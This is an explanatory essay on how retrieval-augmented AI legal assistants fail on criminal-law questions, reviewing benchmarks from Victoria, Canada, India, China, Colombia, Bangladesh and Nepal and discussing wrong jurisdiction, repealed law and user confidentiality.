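A chatbot that gave Cooper such advice would have been answering from its training alone. If it had first searched a library of Michigan judgments, it might have found that a jury can infer an intent to kill from the firing of a gun, wherever the bullets land. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) checked the statutes and precedents that language models cited in their essays, and found that every model made fewer errors when given the relevant law. Without the statutes, OpenAI's o3 got 35% of these references wrong. Criminal procedure had the highest error rate of any subject, at 41%.

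Looking up the law can reduce an assistant's errors and still leave many. The assistant may search badly, misread what it finds, or leave out the part that matters.

### Five ways for an answer to fail

1. The assistant invents an authority. A lawyer asks whether the police needed a warrant to search the bicycle suspect's house, and the answer cites a High Court ruling of 2014, with a plausible name and number, that no court ever gave.

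2. It cites a real source that does not support the claim. A public defender told Cheong and colleagues what can happen when a lawyer asks the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer may say that the courts are split and cite a real case for one side, but the case does not say that.

3. It never finds the right passage. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked LexisNexis's assistant about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts but were doing something immoral anyway. The assistant relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

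4. It finds the right passage and misapplies it. The assistant correctly reports that theft requires an intention to keep the bicycle for good. It then concludes that a man who was riding it back to its owner is guilty, because he meant to take it.

5. It tells the truth but omits the decisive exception or warning. A man on bail for assaulting his wife asks whether she may visit him. The assistant replies, correctly, that no law stops her. It doesn't mention that his bail conditions forbid any contact with her, so he could go to jail for letting her in.

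A single answer can contain more than one error. Magesh and colleagues describe the LexisNexis tool's reply to a question about drivers who cannot show identification. The tool said that the police may search the car for documents, relied on the California case *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, with a link. *Lopez* is a real case, but it overruled *Arturo D.* A defence lawyer who trusted the answer would have given up a good argument, based on *Lopez*, for excluding the evidence.

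Researchers also disagree about which of these failures to call hallucinations, so their percentages are hard to compare. Some count any statement that the retrieved passages do not support, and under that definition an accurate summary of an overruled case would pass. Magesh and colleagues would fail the same summary, because they count every answer that is wrong or that cites a source which does not support it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose a stricter test. They want testers to check whether an authority justifies each important claim, given the court, the date and the stage of the case, and to look at the authorities that the answer left out. This test comes closest to what a defendant needs, but it also takes the most work.

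### A test on Victorian criminal law

To repair an assistant, a developer has to know whether to replace the retriever or the language model. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) tried to trace each wrong answer about criminal law to the component that caused it. They split the Criminal Charge Book, a guide for judges from the Judicial College of Victoria in Australia, into 4,876 passages. They picked some at random and wrote 100 questions that each needed, as far as possible, one particular passage. The questions avoided that passage's wording, so a retriever had to match the meaning. Legal experts wrote a full reference answer to every question.

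Butler and Butler then tested every pairing of three retrievers with two language models. The retrievers were Google's Gemini Embedding 001, OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large and Kanon 2 Embedder, a specialised legal product. The language models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. All six combinations answered the same 100 questions, so no retriever or model could score higher because its questions were easier.

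Each answer received three marks of 1 or 0:

- *c* (correctness) is 1 if the answer entails the reference answer.
- *g* (groundedness) is 1 if the retrieved passages support the answer, whether or not they are relevant.
- *r* (retrieval accuracy) is 1 if the retriever found the passage that the question was written for. It depends only on the retriever, so it is the same for both language models.

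The marks then sort every answer:

1. If *g* = 0, the answer is a hallucination, even if it happens to be correct.
2. If *g* = 1, *c* = 0 and *r* = 0, it is a retrieval error.
3. If *g* = 1, *c* = 0 and *r* = 1, it is a reasoning error.
4. If *g* = 1 and *c* = 1, it is a success, whatever *r* is.

Suppose a user asks about a man who walked through an open door to steal a bicycle. If the retriever returns only passages on robbery and the model reports them accurately, the wrong answer is a retrieval error. If the retriever also returns the passage on burglary but the model still follows the ones on robbery, the wrong answer is a reasoning error. If the model states the burglary rule correctly but no retrieved passage contains it, Butler and Butler call the answer a hallucination, because the user can't verify it from the sources.

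| Language model | Retriever | Correct | Grounded | Right passage found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kanon 2 Embedder | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text Embedding 3 Large | 77% | 96% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Embedding 001 | 75% | 92% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | Kanon 2 Embedder | 93% | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | Text Embedding 3 Large | 76% | 87% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini Embedding 001 | 73% | 82% | 53% |

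Correctness can exceed retrieval accuracy, as it does in every row, because a model can answer from its training, or the retriever can miss the labelled passage but find another that gives the same rule. The table allows a rough check on which happened. With Text Embedding 3 Large, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 77 correct answers and only 4 ungrounded ones, so at least 73 answers were both correct and grounded. The retriever found the labelled passage for only 52 questions, so other passages supported a correct answer for at least 21. Many points evidently appear in the book more than once, and the retrieval score therefore understates how often the search was good enough.

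Changing the retriever changed correctness by up to 20 percentage points, while changing the language model changed it by one or two. Butler and Butler tested whether chance could explain these differences, using a statistical model that allows for some questions being harder than others. Chance alone was very unlikely to produce the retriever's effect on correctness (p < 0.001). They detected no effect of the language model on correctness (p = 0.499), as two equally good models would show a gap this large about half the time.

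Groundedness depended on both the retriever and the language model, and the effect of one depended on the other. GPT-5.2 was 9 or 10 points less grounded than Gemini 3.1 Pro with the two weaker retrievers, but there was no detectable difference with Kanon 2. Butler and Butler suggest that GPT-5.2 is more likely to make things up when the passages it receives are irrelevant. This would matter a good deal in Malawi, where the ruling a lawyer needs may not be in any library, so even an excellent retriever would often return irrelevant passages.

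### Does retrieval set the ceiling?

In Butler and Butler's table, correctness exceeded retrieval accuracy every time. This contradicts a literal reading of their conclusion that retrieval limits how well many modern legal assistants can perform. It is more plausible that improving the search is usually the best way to improve the answers, but the experiment supports this less than the p-values suggest.

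A test can show that a component matters only if it includes good and bad versions of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both leading models, so it isn't surprising that swapping them changed little. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared models that differed much more in ability. It used questions on a national civil code and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. With the same keyword search, the small open model Llama 3 8B hallucinated in 46% of its answers and GPT-5 in 8%. For an office choosing between a small free model and an expensive one, the language model may well matter more than the retriever.

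The two general-purpose retrievers were also close to each other, at 52% and 53% for retrieval and within three points on correctness. Almost the whole effect therefore comes from Kanon 2. Isaacus, the company that Butler and Butler founded, makes Kanon 2 and paid for the benchmark. They disclose this and have published the data and code, so others can check the result. Still, people who know their product's strengths may unintentionally write questions that suit it.

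*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) independently tested 46 search set-ups on Canadian judgments, and Kanon 2 did slightly worse than the other embedding models. In a plain search with medium-sized passages, its top ten results included 34% of the judgments that legal annotators had chosen, against 38% for Gemini Embedding 001, which had scored 33 points below Kanon 2 in the Victorian test. The order was the same for shorter and longer passages. The Canadian test isn't neutral either, because a Gemini model wrote its questions, which may have helped Google's retriever. Even so, a lawyer in Lilongwe can't assume that the model that did best in Victoria will also do best on Malawian bail rulings.

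The grading is a smaller worry, although GPT-5.2 marked all the answers, including its own. Butler and Butler put its grading accuracy at 99% after an internal review, but don't say how many answers they checked. GPT-5.2 gave its own answers slightly lower marks for correctness than Gemini's, and any bias towards itself would not explain why both models did better with Kanon 2. The retrieval scores didn't depend on GPT-5.2's grading, because they were based on whether the one passage labelled for each question was retrieved.

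It matters more for real tools that Butler and Butler used a basic search with default settings. Commercial developers often add keyword search or a reranker, a second model that processes the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the results. In the Canadian test, reranking raised Kanon 2's share of chosen judgments from 35% to 41% with long passages, though it did not help every retriever. A better search process might narrow the large gap between retrievers seen in the Victorian results.

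The benchmark also has no category for omissions. If the assistant leaves out an exception that the reference answer contains, its answer counts as incorrect, and the tree attributes the error to retrieval or reasoning. If the reference answer leaves it out as well, the assistant gets full marks, so the reply to the man on bail could score as correct and grounded. Abstentions, by contrast, score too low. "I cannot answer this, please call the duty lawyer" does not entail the reference answer, so it scores the same on correctness as confident bad advice, even though the difference could be a year in prison for a defendant.

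### Given the right judgments

Zhao and colleagues separated searching from reading more directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write questions based on real judgments, half in the style of laypeople and half in the style of lawyers. Law students and a paralegal then searched for relevant judgments, another Gemini model drafted answers from those judgments, and the students and paralegal edited the drafts. The final 532 questions cover matters that ordinary people encounter, such as tenancy, benefits and some crime.

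One question came from someone whose former partner kept entering the house even after the police got involved. Two of the retrievers returned a judgment about officers who had entered a murder suspect's home without permission. The judgment shares much of the question's vocabulary, but in it the police are the ones who entered the home, and it doesn't help the person asking. This is a document-level retrieval mismatch, in which the retriever picks a passage from the wrong document because the text resembles the question.

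This mistake is easy to make in legal libraries because hundreds of bail rulings contain a sentence stating that the applicant has a fixed address. Once software separates that sentence from the rest of the judgment, the passage may not show whether the charge was theft or murder, or whether the court granted bail. Larger passages generally worked better in the Canadian test, which fits this explanation. Developers can also attach a short description of the whole judgment to each passage before computing its embedding.

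To measure how much bad searches worsened the answers, Zhao and colleagues ran each language model twice. In one run, the model could retrieve passages only from the judgments the annotators had chosen. In the other, it had to search the whole library. A grading model then split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the reference answer and the documents.

| Language model | Claims that match the reference answer: right judgments / real search | Claims that the documents support: right judgments / real search |
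| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% / 43% | 78% / 77% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% / 49% | 80% / 74% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 58% / 42% | 75% / 71% |

Real search lowered agreement with the reference answers by 14 to 16 points, so retrieval matters here too. But even when given the right judgments, the models made many claims that the documents did not support. The researchers read 25 of Gemma's unsupported claims and found that about 42% were harmless introductions or summaries that the grader had marked too strictly, and the rest were errors. They estimate that between 8% and 29% of all claims were hallucinations.

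The genuine errors look like the result of careless reading. One answer presented a minority opinion as the law. Another changed "shall not" to "may not", which in a rule on forced confessions could turn a ban into a matter for the judge's discretion. A third cited a document saying that lawyer-client privilege prevented a disclosure, but stated the opposite. A better retriever would not have corrected any of these answers, because the assistant already had the right text.

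The low agreement with the reference answers exaggerates the problem, because models lost points for saying too much. In a sample of 25 of Qwen's unmatched claims, 20 were irrelevant or too detailed, and only 2 were hallucinations. The models were also small or fairly old, and a stronger one would probably read the judgments better. Still, the Canadian results support a more modest conclusion than Butler and Butler's: better retrieval removes many errors, but models still misread the judgments they retrieve.

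### Commercial tools in 2024 and newer tests

Legal publishers once advertised retrieval as nearly eliminating hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval had cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested these claims in the spring of 2024. They registered 202 questions in advance, so that they could not later select the ones that made the products look bad, and graded the answers by hand.

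LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, answering accurately 65% of the time and hallucinating 17% of the time. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its responses were incomplete, meaning it refused to answer or cited nothing for its main points. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal library to search.

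Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, so the language model was probably the main limit on its accuracy in 2024. Westlaw's assistant often found the right case but then reported the opposite of what the court had decided, or treated a party's argument as the court's ruling.

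Ask Practical Law AI made a mistake about dying declarations, which are statements by people who believe they are about to die. Courts normally exclude statements made outside the courtroom, but an American federal rule makes an exception for dying declarations only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. According to the assistant's answer, the exception could in theory apply to any case. A defence lawyer in a robbery trial who believed this might not object to a statement that the judge should have excluded.

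The questions were deliberately hard, so the error rates of 17% and 33% don't estimate how often these tools fail in everyday use. The figures are also more than two years old, and the publishers have since changed their products. They refuted the advertising, but a lawyer can no longer use them to predict how a current subscription will perform.

Newer tests still find errors, mostly in systems that researchers built themselves. In the eight systems that Das and colleagues examined, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, though most of these answers had only one such claim. The systems covered data protection and civil law rather than criminal law, and some used models that were already old.

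Das and colleagues also tested most of the systems on 142 questions written by an outside legal expert, and report that the same patterns appeared. But the rate for GPT-5 with keyword search, which had been the lowest on the civil code questions, rose from 8% to 34% on the new ones. That 26-point rise is about two-thirds as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B on the original questions. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure from a vendor, including a low one.

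Newer models do not necessarily reduce the problem, either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. It also mentions a federal court that, in October 2026, reviewed filings whose author had copied propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. One such case is little evidence of the tool's error rate, but people who use a legal database's AI tool evidently still need to check its answers.

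### Searching in several steps

The assistants described so far mostly search once and then answer. Many newer ones work as agents, which means the language model plans the research, runs a search, reads the results and decides what to do next. For the bicycle suspect, an agent could find the bail statute, see that it refers to separate guidelines, and search for those before answering. An assistant that searches only once would miss the guidelines unless they resembled the original question.

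Repeated searching seems to find more relevant judgments, though the gains in the Canadian test were small. Over three rounds, Zhao and colleagues had a model draft an answer and use the draft in the next search. The draft contains legal terms that a layperson's question lacks, so it should resemble the judgments more closely. For the best retriever, the share of chosen judgments in the top ten rose from 45% to 46%, and the relevant ones also moved up the list.

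Each step can introduce an error. If an agent handles each step correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets through eight steps without a mistake only 0.97⁸, or 78%, of the time. Real agents can do better, because a later search may correct an earlier error, or worse, if an early misreading misdirects all the later searches.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined such errors in 3,414 tasks on Chinese law. Most of the agents had 14 tools, including searches for statutes and cases and a way to look up the exact text of an article. A grading model then checked each agent's final answer and the full record of its work for 27 classes of error. Nineteen are legal errors, such as a wrong deadline or an invented fact. The other eight concern the research process, such as settling on a conclusion too early, forgetting what the user asked or misreading a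 search result.

One of the legal classes is omitting an exception, which Legal RAG Bench cannot record. Zhou and colleagues count the omission only if the exception would change the outcome. This restriction is sensible because a grader could otherwise fault almost any answer for leaving something out.

Every system made at least one error in most tasks, with rates ranging from 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 99%. A single error anywhere in the record counted, so these figures don't mean that nine answers in ten were wrong. For the questions with fixed answers, Zhou and colleagues had also kept only those that six other models failed on all four attempts, which removed most of the easy ones. The grading model agreed with human experts on 87% of a sample of decisions, so some of the errors it flagged may be false alarms. Criminal procedure, with a legal-error rate of 95%, was among the worst subjects,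 as it had been in the Japanese exam.

On questions with a fixed answer, 68% of the correct responses, averaged across the systems, still contained at least one legal error in the reasoning. An assistant might rightly advise the bicycle suspect to apply for bail but give a reason that Malawian law does not recognise. A tester who marked only the conclusion would pass this advice, but the magistrate would hear the reason and might refuse bail because of it.

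Errors also tended to occur together. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal appeared in the same answer 2.8 times as often as they would by chance (a lift of 2.8). If each error occurred in 10% of answers, for example, both would occur in 2.8% of answers rather than 1%. A lawyer who spots a wrong appeal deadline should therefore also check whether the answer names the right court.

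Zhou and colleagues did not run the same models with a single search, so their results can't show whether agents make more mistakes than simpler assistants. They did compare ways of organising the work, including ReAct, a simpler method that alternates between reasoning and searching, and LawThinker, which adds a separate stage in which the agent checks the sources it has found. With GPT-5.4, 46% of tasks had a process error under LawThinker, compared with 60% under ReAct. With the other four models, process errors were more common under LawThinker, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. LawThinker did not reduce the share of tasks with a legal error by more than a fraction of a point for any model.

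## Law from the wrong country, the wrong date or another language

An assistant can find a real text, read it correctly and mention its exceptions, and the advice can still be wrong because the text does not govern the case. The applicable law is the set of rules that the court hearing a case has to use for the events in question. A rule has to match the case in three respects:

1. Place: it belongs to the law of the country, and sometimes the state or province, whose courts are trying the defendant.
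2. Date: it was in force at the time that counts. For the definition of a crime, this is normally the day of the act. For procedure, it is often the day of the step that the police or court are taking.
3. Court: it binds the court in question. A Malawian magistrate must follow Malawi's Supreme Court of Appeal but can treat an English judgment only as persuasive. A 14-year-old accused of stealing a bicycle goes to a child justice court, which has its own rules.

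Suppose the bicycle suspect in Lilongwe asks how long the police can hold him, and the assistant's library includes a guide to English law. The assistant answers that the limit is usually 24 hours, and that magistrates can extend it to 96 hours for more serious offences. The guide supports every word, so the answer is grounded. But Malawi's constitution requires the police to bring him before a court within 48 hours, or on the next court day. If he relied on the 96-hour limit, he might spend two extra days in a cell without objecting. Opening the link to the guide would only reassure him, unless he noticed that it covered English law.

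### The same problem in three cities

The accuracy of a chatbot's legal answers can vary a lot even between large English-speaking cities. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) collected 100 problems posted on a Reddit legal advice forum, a quarter of them about crime or traffic. They removed anything that pointed to a particular country, then put each problem to three models from late 2024 as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to name a law and summarise it, with no library to consult. Two lawyers looked up each provision and compared it with the summary. A slightly wrong subsection number counted as a minor error, and a summary wrong in most essential respects counted as a major one.

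| City | Any error, all questions | Major error, all questions | Any error, crime and traffic | Major error, crime and traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 41% | 11% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Major errors in answers about crime and traffic were almost five times as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles. Each city's rate comes from only 75 answers, so the ratio is rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

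One of the Sydney questions concerned a defendant who was considering running away before his final court date. The model replied that the court could continue without him and issue a warrant, and cited section 176 of a New South Wales statute on the administration of sentences. That section exists, but it covers offenders who challenge a parole decision in the Supreme Court. Fewer than 1% of the answers named a law that did not exist, so a user who checked only that the statute was real would have caught almost none of the errors.

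Curran and colleagues suggest that models know less about smaller places because people have written less about their laws. Within Australia, 39% of the answers that cited the national employment statute had errors, as did all 32 that cited the state tenancy statute. But it may also be harder to cite the right provision when the law is scattered across many statutes. The models cited 78 different laws for London and only 37 for Los Angeles, since California gathers most of its rules into a few large codes. The study can't separate these explanations. If the amount of published text is the main cause, models would probably do worse on Malawi's law than on Sydney's, which matters for the Malawian lawyers who already use ordinary chatbots.

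### Recognising the law and stating it in Colombia

Newer models still make many errors of this kind. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models, again without a library or internet access, on 1,042 questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best model on the 305 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. No model scored above 0.451 out of 1 on the 737 questions that required a written answer.

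The 90% and 45% figures aren't directly comparable, because the written questions were different and were scored differently. Three quarters of the written score depends on how well the facts match an expert's answer, and one quarter on how similar the overall meaning is. An answer can lose points for adding correct details that the expert left out. A legal expert and two students marked 323 answers without knowing which model had written them, and rated 42% useful to a practising lawyer. A language-model grader had rated only 9% of them useful. The human figure is more believable, but it still means that most of the answers were not useful.

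Of 5,140 numbered references to Colombian law in the models' answers, 53% were correct, 45% pointed to a real provision that didn't support the statement, and fewer than 2% were invented. GPT-5.4 got 90% right, while the weakest model got 23%. GPT-5.4 also did the marking, but on average it marked its own answers more harshly than the other models', and the human team agreed with 91% of its decisions about whether an answer contained a bad citation.

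The models did worst on questions about a single exact fact, such as which article of a 2022 statute lists a conciliator's duties. They did better at explaining exceptions and distinguishing between concepts. Criminal law was one of the best areas for written answers, with a score of 0.42, compared with 0.31 for administrative law. The benchmark covers only Colombia, so it can't show whether models know Colombian law less well than, say, Spanish law.

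How well an answer addressed a Colombian user's question had almost no relationship with whether it was correct (a rank correlation of 0.08), so the user could not have picked out the good answers that way. Asking several models wouldn't have helped much. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model. Asking one model the same question repeatedly may be more informative. In the three-city test, answers that a model gave more consistently over ten attempts contained fewer errors.

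### One section number, two crimes

On 1 July 2024 India replaced its Penal Code of 1860 with the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, and its Code of Criminal Procedure of 1973 with the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita. Suppose a man kills his neighbour on 20 June 2024. The police open a case the next day and send their report to the court in September, and the trial starts in 2025. An assistant would have to work out the applicable law as follows:

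1. The old penal code defines the crime and its punishment. Article 20 of India's constitution forbids convicting anyone except under a law in force at the time of the act, or imposing a heavier penalty than that law allowed. Section 358 of the new penal code, which repeals the old one, preserves liability for earlier offences. The charge is therefore murder under section 302 of the old code.
2. The old procedure code governs the rest of the police investigation. Section 531 of the new procedure code provides that investigations, trials and appeals already pending on 1 July 2024 continue under the old rules.
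3. The new procedure code probably governs the trial, because no trial was pending on 1 July. The Allahabad High Court took this view in *Deepu v. State of U.P.* (2024), although Indian high courts have not all drawn the line in the same place.

Suppose the man's brother asks what sentence "section 302" carries, and the library contains only the new codes. Section 302 of the old penal code punishes murder with death or life imprisonment, but in the new code the same section number covers words or gestures deliberately meant to wound someone's religious feelings, which carry up to a year in prison. The assistant could quote the current statute accurately and tell the family of a man facing a possible death sentence that he faces at most a year in prison.

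Researchers still build datasets on the old numbers. Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROSLEX*, present 1,623 sets of case facts from Indian Supreme Court judgments of 1950 to 2016, which legal experts labelled with seven sections of the 1860 code. Here is what those section numbers refer to now:

| Section | Crime in the old code | Same number in the new code | Where the old crime is now |
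| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 147 | Rioting | Waging war against the government | 191 |
| 201 | Making evidence of a crime disappear | A public servant drawing up a false document to cause injury | 238 |
| 302 | Murder | Wounding religious feelings | 103 |
| 376 | Rape | None | 64 |
| 420 | Cheating | None | 318 |
| 498A | Cruelty to a wife | None | 85 |
| 506 | Criminal intimidation | None | 351 |

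The new code ends at section 358, so a user who looks up section 420 in it finds nothing and can tell something is wrong. Looking up section 147, 201 or 302 is more dangerous because it gives a plausible answer about the wrong crime.

The labels in *PROSLEX* are right for the judgments they describe, and courts will need the old code for years to try earlier offences. But if a developer used the dataset to test an assistant for people accused of offences under the new code, the test would mark answers that name the wrong section as correct. Section 302 is also ambiguous between countries, because Bangladesh still uses the 1860 code, where it means murder.

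Limiting the assistant to laws from before the offence can also hurt the defendant. Under India's old procedure code, a prisoner awaiting trial could usually obtain release after serving half the maximum sentence. Section 479 of the new code reduces this to a third for first-time offenders, with exceptions for the most serious crimes. In August 2024 the Supreme Court applied the change to prisoners whose cases had begun before July. If the assistant ignored the new code, a first-time defendant accused of a theft with a maximum sentence of three years would wait 18 months for release instead of 12.

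### Why similarity search misses repeal

Repealing a section doesn't change its words, so the old murder provision had the same embedding on 1 July 2024 as the day before. Its replacement uses very similar words, which have a very similar embedding. If someone asks about the punishment for murder, small differences in wording decide which version ranks higher, and keyword search has the same problem.

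De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, gives an example from Brazil, where Article 6 of the constitution lists social rights. An assistant asked whether a right to housing existed in 1999 may retrieve the current article, which includes housing, and wrongly say yes, because Brazil added that right in 2000. The remedy is to store every version of every provision with the dates it took effect and ended, and to filter by date before comparing meanings.

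The law can also change while the text stays the same. Brazil's constitution has protected the presumption of innocence in the same words since 1988. In 1991 the Supreme Court allowed the state to imprison a defendant after a first unsuccessful appeal, even if he could appeal again. The court reversed itself in 2009, went back to the earlier rule in 2016, and reversed itself again in 2019. A library that dated only the constitutional text would not show whether a defendant had to go to prison while his appeal continued, so it would also have to link the text to each of these rulings.

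De Martim's paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often assistants make such mistakes. But the mechanism is hard to dispute, because a similarity score doesn't measure whether a law is still valid.

### A preference for newer law

Even if every law in the library is correctly dated, somebody has to decide which date in a case determines the law that applies. Huang, Zhou and colleagues studied this problem in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), using Chinese civil judgments. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but a court in 2023 may still have to apply the old law to a guarantee signed in 2016.

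The benchmark has 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which apply the old law. The researchers gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases, without a library, and asked which provisions applied. The score is the number of provisions for which the model and the court chose the same version, divided by the number of provisions that either of them chose. If the court applied two old provisions, and the model named one of them but gave the new version of the other, the model would score one half.

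All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old law. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.6 (82% and 1%) and smallest for GPT-5.4 (70% and 24%). Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the new code where the old law governed.

The models mostly had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it unprompted. They identified which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time and answered more than 80% of abstract questions about the transition correctly. A general reminder to consider when events happened and whether the law was retroactive, without a rule for choosing which law applied, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 14% to 47%. Developers could easily add such a reminder, but it helped some models much less, and Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only to 11%.

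Later models narrowed the gap but did not close it. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score on old-law cases was 41%, compared with 68% on new-law cases at the same settings. More reasoning did not reliably help, and its old-law score fell to 33% at the highest reasoning setting.

These results concern civil law, and the percentages may differ for criminal cases. Models might do better with the ban on retroactive punishment because it is better known than the transitional rules for guarantees. But criminal law makes an exception for lighter penalties. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires courts to give the offender the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced after the offence, although the United States has not accepted that part. An assistant would therefore have to work out both which version of the law was in force and which version is lighter.

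### Given the right section, in Bangla and English

Even with a complete library and a working search, the model still has to use the law it receives, in the user's language. Two studies by the same team tested whether small models can do this, using questions about Bangladeshi statutes.

*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, July 2026) tested three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on the 2022 and 2023 entrance examinations for Bangladeshi lawyers, both in the original Bangla and in a machine translation into English. A question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all three runs. The largest model averaged 38% in English and 16% in Bangla. In earlier trials without retrieved law, the models had repeatedly cited India's procedure code of 1973 instead of Bangladesh's code of 1898. India has since replaced its 1973 code, so the citation could now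 be wrong even for an Indian case.

The original models also answered 44% to 53% of the Bangla questions mostly in English, which would make even a correct answer useless to many defendants. Fine-tuning (further training on a set of examples) reduced this to below 1%. It also seemed to teach the two smaller models to use retrieved law. Retrieval raised or lowered their scores by about one point before fine-tuning and added about eight points afterwards.

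The August study makes that last result less convincing. An examination's answer key gives the correct option but not the section behind it, so a wrong answer may be the fault of either the search or the model. For the new study, which has the same main title, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 150 questions and supplied the governing section each time, along with four others from the same act. They then replaced the governing section with another one to see whether the model had really been using it. A question counted only if the model chose the right answer in all four orderings of the options. These are the scores before fine-tuning:

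| Model | No law supplied | Governing section and four others | Five sections, governing one missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 39% | 57% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 68% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57% | 77% | 64% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70% | 85% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77% | 94% | 79% |

Five of the six models clearly used the section. Fine-tuning did not detectably increase how much the section helped them. Some of the apparent improvement in July probably came from formatting. The scoring program could not read the original 2B model's answers to 26% of the Bangla questions and counted them as wrong. After fine-tuning, that share fell to 0.2%.

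Having the right section of law helped about as much in Bangla as in English, which is encouraging for other languages with little legal text. But on the real examinations, where a search chose the sections, the original Qwen3.5-4B got 29% right in Bangla and 51% in English. Bangla questions may lead to worse searches, or the model may understand them less well, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations. The examinations were also multiple choice, which makes the task easier, as it did in Colombia. Lawyers who checked chatbots' written answers to real questions from a Bangladeshi advice forum found invented citations and dangerous advice.

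### Keyword search on Nepali judgments

Nepali has little digital legal text, which makes it a useful test of legal search. Wagle, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering*, collected about 10,000 Supreme Court judgments, including homicide and unlawful detention cases. Legal scholars wrote 100 questions, each with one correct judgment. Keyword search on passages ranked that judgment first 91% of the time, compared with 75% for the best embedding model and 22% for the weakest. With keyword search on whole judgments, OpenAI's o3 answered 92 of the questions, and human reviewers rated 84% of the answers truthful.

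This suggests that a legal aid office with little money could start with keyword search, a decades-old method, before paying for anything more elaborate, although the questions favoured keyword search. One of them names a school principal, mentions the school's stamp on a contract, and asks on whose behalf the court held that the contract had been made. The judgment contains nearly the same words, and someone who can write this question has more or less read the case already. A prisoner's everyday description of a fight would share far fewer words with the ruling that could help him.

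Keyword search would do even worse in Malawi if a defendant asked in Chichewa and the judgments were in English, because the question and the right passage might share no words. The assistant would have to translate the question first or use an embedding model tested on both languages.

### What a better library can fix

Many of the errors in Colombia and Sydney came from models stating exact provisions from memory, and a complete, current library would probably prevent a large share of them. A Malawian library with a country label on every document could stop an English detention limit from appearing as local law. An Indian library would need both penal codes, the dates for each section, and a table that matches old section numbers to new ones. Somebody would also have to keep updating it, because a library that was accurate when the assistant launched becomes wrong after the next amendment,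 and users get no warning.

Strict filters can also remove useful law. If the Malawian assistant excluded every foreign judgment, it would hide English rulings that a magistrate might find persuasive when no Malawian court has decided the point. A better design would keep these rulings and state clearly that the magistrate doesn't have to follow them.

The facts that determine which law applies must come from the user, because no library contains them. The brother who asks about section 302 knows when the killing happened, but he has no reason to think that the date affects what the number means. Before answering questions about a live case, an assistant should ask where and when the act took place, when the police opened the case, which court is involved and how old the accused is. The model must then apply the transitional rules correctly to the answers, and the Chinese results suggest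 that models often fail to do this. Answering these questions also leads the user to type in details that might help the prosecution.

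## Confidentiality and models run inside the office

Suppose the bicycle suspect types his story into a chatbot. He took the bicycle from outside the market on Tuesday night, meant to bring it back on Friday, and wants to know whether that is theft. The chatbot explains the law correctly, and he follows its advice to tell the police nothing until he has seen a lawyer. The police then search his phone and find the conversation, which gives the place, the day, an admission that he took the bicycle and the defence he plans to use. The right to silence probably won't help him, because nobody forced him to type. If he had told a lawyer the same thing, the prosecution could not have made either of them repeat it.

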